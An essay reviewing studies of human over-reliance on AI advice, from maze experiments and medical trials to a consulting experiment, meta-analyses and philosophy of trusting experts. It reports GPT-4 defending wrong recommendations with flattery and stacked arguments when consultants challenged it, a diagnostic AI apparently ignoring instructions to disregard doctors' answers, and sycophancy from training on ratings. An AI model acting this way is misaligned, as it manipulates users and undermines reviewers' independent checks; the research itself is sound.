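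The first study varied maze size. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where solving the maze from scratch took the most effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

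Two more studies varied how easy the route was to follow. A written list of steps, such as "left, up, right", led to more over-reliance than a highlighted line and was no more helpful than no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them, and each saw only about three wrong suggestions.

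In the fourth study, participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, and they over-relied less when they could earn 50. Highlighting the route, which made checking easier, had more than twice the effect of the larger bonus on the scale used in the statistical analysis.

In the last study, people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with the route shown as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to measure how much each person would give up for the route. People gave up about 17 more credits in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the choices suggest that people will trade some pay for less effort.

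These studies count every wrong answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance, including answers from people who tried to solve the maze themselves and reached the same wrong exit by mistake. Such mistakes are more likely in a larger maze, so part of the increase in measured over-reliance between small and medium mazes may not reflect reliance. The results for rewards and clearer routes are less open to this objection, because the researchers compared mazes of the same size.

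The routes were also ideal certificates because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, so the results may not apply to omissions such as the missing exemption.

### What would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that a polished document with no quick way to check it will often go unchecked. Both also predict that making errors easier to see will help, either because visible errors attract attention or because checking then takes less effort. Skitka's written scenarios also fit both accounts, because the students had the gauge readings and their reliability in front of them, so they had nothing to look up and could not miss anything.

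The accounts differ on whether people will make checks that are easy and clearly worthwhile. If over-reliance is a choice, we would expect the accountant to make the ten-minute check of her memo that is worth the time and skip the longer rereading that isn't. If it is a bias, she may skip even the ten-minute check, and warnings or a higher penalty may not change that.

Students in Skitka's simulator followed most of the wrong instructions, even though checking took only a glance. This doesn't clearly show bias, because they may have thought even a glance wasn't worth it. Only about one instruction in 16 was wrong, looking away from the target could make their tracking worse, and they earned course credit for taking part.

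The pilots' memories are harder to explain as a choice. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who had chosen not to look should know that she hadn't seen the evidence, but these pilots apparently believed they had, which fits a failure of attention better.

Visual search provides some evidence for both sides. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn and notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Incentives seem to influence how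 carefully people look, but not enough to offset the rarity of targets.

The idea that people choose whether to check is also hard to disprove, because Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort against the benefits subconsciously. Whenever someone skips a check, a defender of this view can say that the effort must have felt too great. To test it fairly, researchers would first have to measure how much people want to avoid the effort, perhaps by asking how much pay they would give up to do so, as in the maze study. They could then tell reviewers how often the system is wrong and set the reward for catching an error well above that amount. Reviewers who were weighing effort against benefits would nearly always check. If many still didn't, but did check identical drafts that they believed came from an equally reliable colleague, that would be good evidence of a bias towards automation.

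## How often professionals accept wrong answers from language models

Researchers measure over-reliance on language models by giving professionals answers that are sometimes wrong and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept. In medical experiments published in 2026, doctors accepted between a quarter and four fifths of the wrong answers. The range is wide partly because the experiments presented the answers in different ways, and partly because researchers counted different things.

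### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Suppose the accountant thinks her client has owned his shares for six years, and the model's memo says four. If the memo is right, she should change her mind, and if she is right, she should keep her answer. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at the other, so each needs its own rate:

- The adoption rate covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the model's answer.
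- The resistance rate covers cases where her first answer was right and the model's was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her own answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, adoption rate and resistance rate. They come from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues, who call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally both rates would be 100 percent. Someone who accepts every answer from the model has an adoption rate of 100 percent and a resistance rate of zero, and someone who ignores the model has the reverse.

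Average accuracy can rise a great deal even when the resistance rate is zero. Suppose that on 100 questions, the accountant alone gets 70 right and the model gets 90 right. On 25 of them she is wrong and the model is right, and on 5 she is right and the model is wrong. If she adopts 20 of the 25 right answers and all 5 wrong ones, her score still rises from 70 to 85. Resisting the 5 wrong answers would have raised it to 90. A more accurate model gives her fewer wrong answers to resist, so failing to resist them lowers her average less.

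Both rates require a first answer. The accountant has no first answer on the foreign exemption, so researchers could count only how many wrong memos she accepts. The rates also don't measure errors of omission well, because a memo that leaves out an exemption contains no wrong statement for her to reject.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues measured both rates in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. They built CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and shows the passages it used. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitations did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

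Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over the 736 decisions.

| Physician's answer alone | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians corrected 110 errors and gave up 23 right answers. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3 percent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and resisted it in 64.6 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. CORA's answer was also right in six of the 23 reversals, so over-reliance on CORA can't explain those six.

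The physicians' overall accuracy rose by almost 12 points, but CORA made them considerably less accurate on the questions it got wrong. CORA was wrong in 92 of the decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these (52 percent) on their own, but in only 31 (34 percent) after they saw CORA's answer.

Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

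| | A passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians could not reliably tell a passage that showed the answer was correct from one that only concerned the right disease and drug. The accountant could make the same mistake with a translated statute. If the memo cites a real provision on share sales, its relevance may lead her to drop her correct suspicion that a tax treaty overrides it.

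This is the best evidence so far on how citations affect reliance, but it has serious weaknesses. The 35 percent figure comes from only 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17 to 53 percent. The interval for the 92 percent figure is 79 to 100 percent. The intervals don't overlap, so there is probably a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

The study also doesn't show that the citations caused the physicians to switch. It didn't randomly assign good or bad passages to the answers, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her first choice might have judged the passage generously and also been more willing to switch. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show some physicians a wrong answer with a convincing passage, and others the same answer with an irrelevant passage or none. The study had no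 group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from a second look at the question.

CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Chanda and colleagues chose it because a clinic could keep patient data on its own computers, but stronger models existed. When it used GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93 percent of a larger set of similar questions correctly. A frontier model of late 2026 would presumably give physicians fewer wrong answers, but nobody has measured whether the remaining errors would come with more convincing passages.

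### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by the result, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was sensible given what the person could know at the time. By outcome, every physician who gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one over-relied on it.

Grading the same dermatology decisions by strategy gives quite a different picture. In 144 of them, a passage seemed to support CORA's answer and only one of CORA and the physician was right. CORA was right in 121 of these. A physician who knew this, and had no particular reason to trust her own answer more than usual, should have switched to CORA's answer every time. That would have produced 121 right answers, while the physicians' actual choices produced 101. In another 75 decisions, only one of the two was right but no passage seemed to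 support CORA's answer. CORA was still right in 50 of these, and the physicians ended up right in 40.

So the physicians may have relied on CORA too little overall, even though they gave up right answers too often when it was wrong. But they couldn't have known these figures, because nobody told them how accurate CORA was or whether any of its answers were correct. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but giving up a correct diagnosis of melanoma is worse than keeping a wrong diagnosis for a harmless rash.

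To judge a person's strategy for accepting or rejecting a model's answers, researchers need to know what she had seen of the model's past performance and how sure she was of her own answer. Most trials report only outcomes because those are much easier to count.

### Deliberately flawed advice

In the dermatology study, CORA made its own mistakes, but researchers can learn more from fewer participants if they plant errors and decide at random who sees them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) used this design with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate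 errors in three of the cases.

Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group got about 62 percent of the flawed cases right, a drop of almost 29 points. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

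However, the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Some of the 29-point difference may therefore come from help that the second group missed, rather than from right answers it gave up. The trial can't separate the two because the physicians did not record a diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT. It does show that bad advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore it.

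*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives a way to estimate how often doctors would have made the same mistake as an AI assistant without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset.

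When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion 55.8 percent of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't. Doctors and models make similar mistakes on difficult cases, so many of the matches that look like over-reliance would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may be over-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped the doctors. The share of consultations in which they listed the correct diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

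Studies that count only how often people agree with wrong answers therefore overstate over-reliance. The dermatology study avoids this by recording each physician's own answer first.

### Good advice left unused

The dermatology physicians also rejected 61 of the 171 right answers that would have corrected a mistake. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, found the same problem in a less artificial task. They asked 101 non-specialist US physicians to write treatment plans for real questions that other doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote some plans with conventional resources and some with access to GPT-5.4.

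Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but the researchers found in the chat transcripts that physicians had left out many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. If the physicians had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone. Some physicians hardly used the tool, and those who used it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case.

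Wu and colleagues also tested the AI systems alone. More than 80 percent of the systems' potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test. A physician who rejected every wrong recommendation would not catch these errors.

### Management consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment outside medicine, conducted with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It tested GPT-4 in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that GPT-4 handled well, and AI made their work faster and better.

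The other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 would get the task wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time |
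|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

The consultants had reason to try hard, because their results could affect their bonuses and their supervisors would hear about the best performers. Among consultants who would have been right alone, GPT-4 misled about 16 percent of those given only the tool and about 29 percent of those also given the introduction, assuming it helped nobody who would otherwise have been wrong. The real shares could be higher, because any consultants GPT-4 did help would offset some of those it misled. The introduction, which taught people to use the tool but not to check it, seems to have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant.

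Dell’Acqua and colleagues also had people who did not know the right answer grade how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Among consultants working without AI, recommendations of the wrong brand averaged 5.3 out of 10 and recommendations of the right brand averaged 6. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations by about 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7. A manager who judged these memos by how well they read would often have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a right one written without it.

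Models have improved so much since 2023 that the accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's tools. A current model might well solve this task. The grading result is more likely to still apply, since newer models write at least as fluently.

Some consultants did question GPT-4's advice. Randazzo and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate its answers on a similar brand task. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4 typically defended its recommendation when a consultant challenged it. Its replies first added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, later replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and then a wider mix of arguments for the same conclusion.

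*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244 consultants. The same number had access to GPT-4 for the brand task in Dell'Acqua's experiment, so the 72 consultants are probably the members of that group who questioned its answers. If so, more than two thirds of the group never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though some may have checked the spreadsheet themselves.

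Walsh doesn't say how many of the 72 accepted a wrong recommendation, or whether they did worse than consultants who asked no questions. The study therefore shows how GPT-4 replied to challenges, but not how much its replies changed people's minds. Even so, a consultant who doubts a figure should look it up in the spreadsheet, because another reply from the model is not an independent check.

### What reduces over-reliance

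Measures that make people more cautious can also lead them to reject good advice. The dermatology physicians had 171 chances to adopt a right answer and 48 to resist a wrong one. A measure that lowered their adoption rate by one percentage point would have to raise their resistance rate by about 3.6 points to keep the number of right answers the same. With a more accurate model, the required increase would usually be larger.

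Suppose a general warning made the physicians reject one in five of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, regardless of whether those answers were right. They would have kept three or four more of their own right answers but missed 22 corrections. The warning would be worthwhile only if giving up a right answer did more than six times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one.

General warnings may have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors. In one, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. People who know only that errors are possible still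 don't know which sentence to check. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving both error checking and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they can accept advice, such as writing down their own answer. All the dermatology physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing CORA's, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no group that did.

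Deciding first may also make people less willing to accept good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view, but hardly helped if they saw them afterwards. But the dermatology physicians improved a lot after deciding first, so this drawback may depend on the task. None of the trials above randomly varied whether people answered first, which is needed to measure both the benefit and the drawback.

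The accountant has another reason to write something down before she opens the memo. If she lists the issues she would expect in any share sale, such as residence, holding periods and treaties, she may notice if the memo omits one. The list would take a few minutes, but it would not reveal an exemption she has never heard of.

**Explanations.** Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

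| GPT-4's output | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The list did worst on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best overall accuracy, 12.2 points above the group without AI. They attribute this to radiologists being better able to spot GPT-4's errors.

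The table supports that explanation only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, they still followed the diagnosis 94 percent of the time, which suggests that many were not checking the reasoning closely. GPT-4 also got 80 percent of its diagnoses right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit.

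According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on wrong answers when those answers contain noticeable inconsistencies or come with sources. Explanations alone can make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

The dermatology results suggest that sources help only readers who can tell whether a passage settles the question. When the physicians judged that no passage supported the answer, they resisted 92 percent of wrong answers but also rejected two thirds of the right ones. Looking for inconsistencies has a different limitation, because a memo can omit an exemption and still be consistent.

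**Experience of errors.** People may also learn to rely less on a tool after seeing it fail, but they seem to adjust too little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, but their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

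The tool was worth 20 cents less with the worst track record than with the best, but people bid only 6 cents less for it. Those who had seen the most reliable version undervalued it most. Some of the gap may exist because people disliked risk or doubted the prompts they had to write themselves. Even so, showing professionals a tool's track record probably won't be enough to make them rely on it appropriately, and those with the best tools may keep ignoring much of the good advice they get.

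## Reviewers who know less than the system

A human reviewer can make AI work worse if the AI is right more often than she is, because when she overrules it she may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Professional rules usually assume that human review improves the work.

### Overruling a more accurate system

Suppose the accountant and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tax treaty covers a particular sale. The AI gets 90 right and she gets 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she does as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others.

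| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant right | 63 | 7 |
| Accountant wrong | 27 | 3 |

The AI is right on 27 of the 34 questions on which they disagree, or 79 percent. If she overrules the AI whenever they disagree, all the final answers are her own, and accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, accuracy falls to 80 percent. They give the same answer on the three questions that both get wrong, so nothing prompts her to look further.

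To do better than the AI alone, she needs some way to recognise when she is right and the AI is wrong. When they disagree, the AI is right 27 times for every 7 times she is. A clue therefore justifies overruling the AI only if it is more than about 3.9 times (27/7) as likely to appear when she is right as when the AI is right.

Her own confidence could be such a clue. Suppose she feels sure on 40 of the questions and overrules the AI only on those. If she gets 38 of them right, accuracy rises to 92 percent, but if she gets only 32 right, it falls to 86 percent. As long as the errors are independent, she should overrule the AI only on questions where she is more likely than the AI to be right.

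She could also know where the AI tends to fail. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions involve recent changes in the law, and the AI gets 12 of those right and 78 of the other 80. If she is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds, she should trust her own answers on the 20 and the AI's on the rest. She would then get 14 of the 20 and 78 of the 80 right, which is again 92 percent.

Or she may have a fact that the AI lacked. If the memo is based on the client having bought his shares in 2022, and the contract in her files shows that he bought them in 2019, she can correct the date no matter how accurate the AI usually is.

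A disagreement can be useful even when she has no such clue, because she can use it to decide which answers to have checked independently. If she sends all 34 disagreements to a local adviser who is always right, accuracy rises to 97 percent. She pays for about five checks for each error she finds, compared with ten if the adviser checks all 100 answers. A reviewer who knows less than the AI can therefore still add a lot if she treats a disagreement as a reason to look something up.

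This works less well if she and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose she is also wrong on eight of the AI's ten errors. They then disagree on 24 questions, the AI is right on 22 of them, and checking every disagreement raises accuracy only to 92 percent. Some overlap is likely. In the Spanish trial, family doctors often made the same mistakes as the AI even when they hadn't seen its suggestions. And the accountant has no answer of her own about the missing foreign exemption to compare with the memo.

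### Whether people and AI do better together

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI.

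| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest because most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, but one comparison is directly relevant to the override calculation. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

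Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In classifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent.

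If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds. A person who always knew which answer to trust would have reached those scores. People came close on the birds but fell far short on the hotel reviews, where they would have scored higher by accepting every answer from the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may also be that people keep their own answer unless something persuades them to change it. This habit would do little harm when they are more accurate than the AI, but a lot when they are less accurate. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using average scores. They would need to know how often people switched to the AI's answer and whether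 they switched on the right questions.

The 2026 update covers far more evidence, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results are also slightly biased against the pairs, because each pair is compared with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, and that higher score may be partly luck.

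Pairs of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task. The accountant, for example, might establish the facts about her client herself and leave the search through foreign law to the model. But this comparison was exploratory, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways from those that aren't. Dividing the work also wouldn't help her judge whether the model had searched the law properly.

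### Doctors, AI and simulated patients

Medicine has some of the best direct comparisons. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. Some saw an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before forming a view. Others answered first, using ordinary references, and could revise after seeing the AI's analysis. Two doctors graded the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps without knowing who had produced them.

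| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors clearly benefited, but there is no sign of complementary performance. There is also no good evidence that they made the AI's work worse, since neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's. The AI-alone score comes from only 30 answers, five for each case, so a two-point gap means little.

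When doctors revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' scores, although GPT-4 scored very well alone. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to having the AI compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. That may be right, but the later group also had more experience with AI. Only 8 percent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

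The trial also casts doubt on the assumption that errors are independent. In a sample of cases where the AI had seen the doctor's answers, its own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent where it had not seen them. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, but it apparently did not always do so. A reviewer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore keep her own view out of the prompt.

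A later comparison found a much larger gap between doctors and AI. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to ask questions, order tests and revise a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent.

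Suppose one of these doctors reviewed the system's diagnoses of the hard cases, and their errors were independent. Out of 100 cases, only the AI would be right in about 53, and only the doctor in about six. Overruling the AI on general judgement would therefore be a bad policy. However, those six are about a third of the 17 cases that the AI got wrong, so a disagreement might be a good reason to order another test.

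The study did not include specialists working in teams, who would often handle such cases in a hospital. It also did not measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with those of doctors.

Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Everett's written cases already contained the patient's history, examination findings and test results, so doctors did not have to decide what to ask or examine. Doctors did have to make those decisions in Microsoft's benchmark, but *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, explains that another language model held the case file and answered their questions. A real patient might forget a symptom, mention it only in passing or look much sicker than the file suggests. The journal's cases also all end in a known diagnosis,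 usually an uncommon one, while many real patients have something ordinary or nothing seriously wrong.

These omissions affect the comparison in both directions. Everett and colleagues point out that language models often train on text that includes similar case descriptions, which may give them an advantage. Simulations also give the doctor and the AI the same information, whereas in a clinic the doctor may know something that nobody wrote down. Such knowledge is one of the few good reasons to overrule a system that is usually right. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI can diagnose well from a written record, but weaker evidence that a doctor who has met the patient should defer to it.

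### Depending on someone who knows more

Long before language models existed, philosophers were asking how a person can rationally rely on someone she cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that someone else has that evidence. He thought that in many cases it would be less rational for her to insist on working the matter out herself, because she would do it badly.

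Scientists depend on each other in this way too. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment. Each had to accept parts of it from colleagues with different expertise. Hardwig thought it better to accept that people can know things on the basis of evidence that only others have, because otherwise perhaps none of the 99 knew the result.

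On this view, the accountant can reasonably believe the memo without learning foreign tax law, but she needs a good reason to think it has a sound basis. When she trusts a local adviser, she assumes that he has read the law or learned it from someone who has. A model, however, can produce a claim about an exemption that no source supports and nobody has worked out.

That difference may matter less than it seems. People reasonably trust a calculator's answer to a sum nobody has done before, because calculators are reliable at sums. The accountant could trust a model in the same way if she had evidence that it was reliable on questions like hers, whether or not it has "reasons" in Hardwig's sense.

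Alvin Goldman examined what such evidence might be in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts. The accountant would face this problem if one model classified the sale as taxable and another classified it as exempt. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record.

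**Arguments.** A novice often cannot judge two experts' premises, but she can notice that one answers objections and the other does not. Goldman thought this could be indirect evidence of expertise, though a skilled debater might just be quick and smooth. Answering objections is even weaker evidence of expertise in a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, as GPT-4 did when the consultants challenged it. Researchers are testing whether critiques and debates between models can make such exchanges more informative.

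**Agreement.** Goldman pointed out that extra supporters add no evidence if they would agree with the first expert whether he was right or wrong, as a guru's followers would. Suppose three models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are almost certainly right, because they will agree on the right answer 72.9 percent of the time and on the wrong one 0.1 percent. If they always make the same errors, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single answer. Models from different companies fall somewhere in between, because they are trained on much of the same text, and the accountant cannot easily tell where.

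**Assessments by others.** Human experts have degrees, licences and colleagues who can vouch for them. A model has scores on benchmarks and professional exams, and sometimes reports from independent testers. These are useful if they cover the right subject. A person who passes a country's tax exam has probably also learned to notice related problems that the exam didn't cover, but it is less clear that a model with the same score has. A high average across many countries would be even weaker evidence of how well a model handles one small country whose laws rarely appear in English.

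**Interests and biases.** A human adviser may recommend a complicated restructuring because it earns him a fee. A model earns no fee, but its developer wants customers to keep using it. Everett and colleagues note that training on human ratings can reward a model for agreeing with users, because people tend to rate agreement highly. The accountant may therefore get a less independent answer if she asks the model to confirm that her client is exempt than if she asks how the sale is taxed.

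Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence a novice could have for deciding whether to trust them. A novice may not understand how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. In principle, this evidence could be much better for models than for people, because researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, and no client could test an adviser that way.

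The accountant may not find a record that fits her question. A company may replace the model a few months after someone tests it. She could test the model herself on her own country's tax law, where she can check the answers, but it may do worse on the law of a country with fewer published sources. Ordinary experience will not provide a record either, because missed exemptions often go unnoticed.

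So someone would have to deliberately produce the most promising kind of evidence for language models. A professional body could pay local advisers to write and mark a few hundred questions on how each country taxes share sales, and repeat the test whenever a new model came out. Each accountant could use the results without knowing the law herself.

### The comparison with doctors and engineers

People who worry about unchecked AI often hear that they already trust experts they can't check. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's technique, and few people who cross a bridge could check the engineer's calculations. The argument is that if this trust is reasonable, relying on a model that is more accurate than most experts should be too.

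The reply is right that relying on work one cannot check is not in itself a problem. The accountant may send the same question to a foreign law firm and accept its answer, so her inability to verify the memo is not enough reason to reject it. But people trust surgeons and engineers partly because of the institutions around them, and a model may not have the same support.

A licence, for example, shows that an examiner has tested the holder, and a regulator can withdraw it if the holder proves incompetent or dishonest. No comparable licence covers a general-purpose model's advice on foreign tax. But a licence is a crude measure, because it sets only a minimum standard, often many years before the client needs advice, and rarely shows how often the holder makes mistakes. A recent test of a model on several hundred relevant cases would be better evidence of its accuracy than a licence is of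 an adviser's.

Liability gives an adviser a reason to be careful and may let the client recover some of the loss from a mistake. A model bears no loss from its mistakes and, unlike Woods's human specialist, takes no responsibility for its advice. But a careful adviser who is liable can still be wrong, and can be less accurate than a model.

The comparison is weakest on shared errors. Suppose 1,000 accountants each put the same question to a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. About 100 accountants will get bad advice, but the other 900 will get different advice, and someone may notice the conflict. If they all ask one model that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, either all of them get bad advice or none do. The average number of bad answers is the same, but a second opinion from a colleague who asked the same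 model provides no check.

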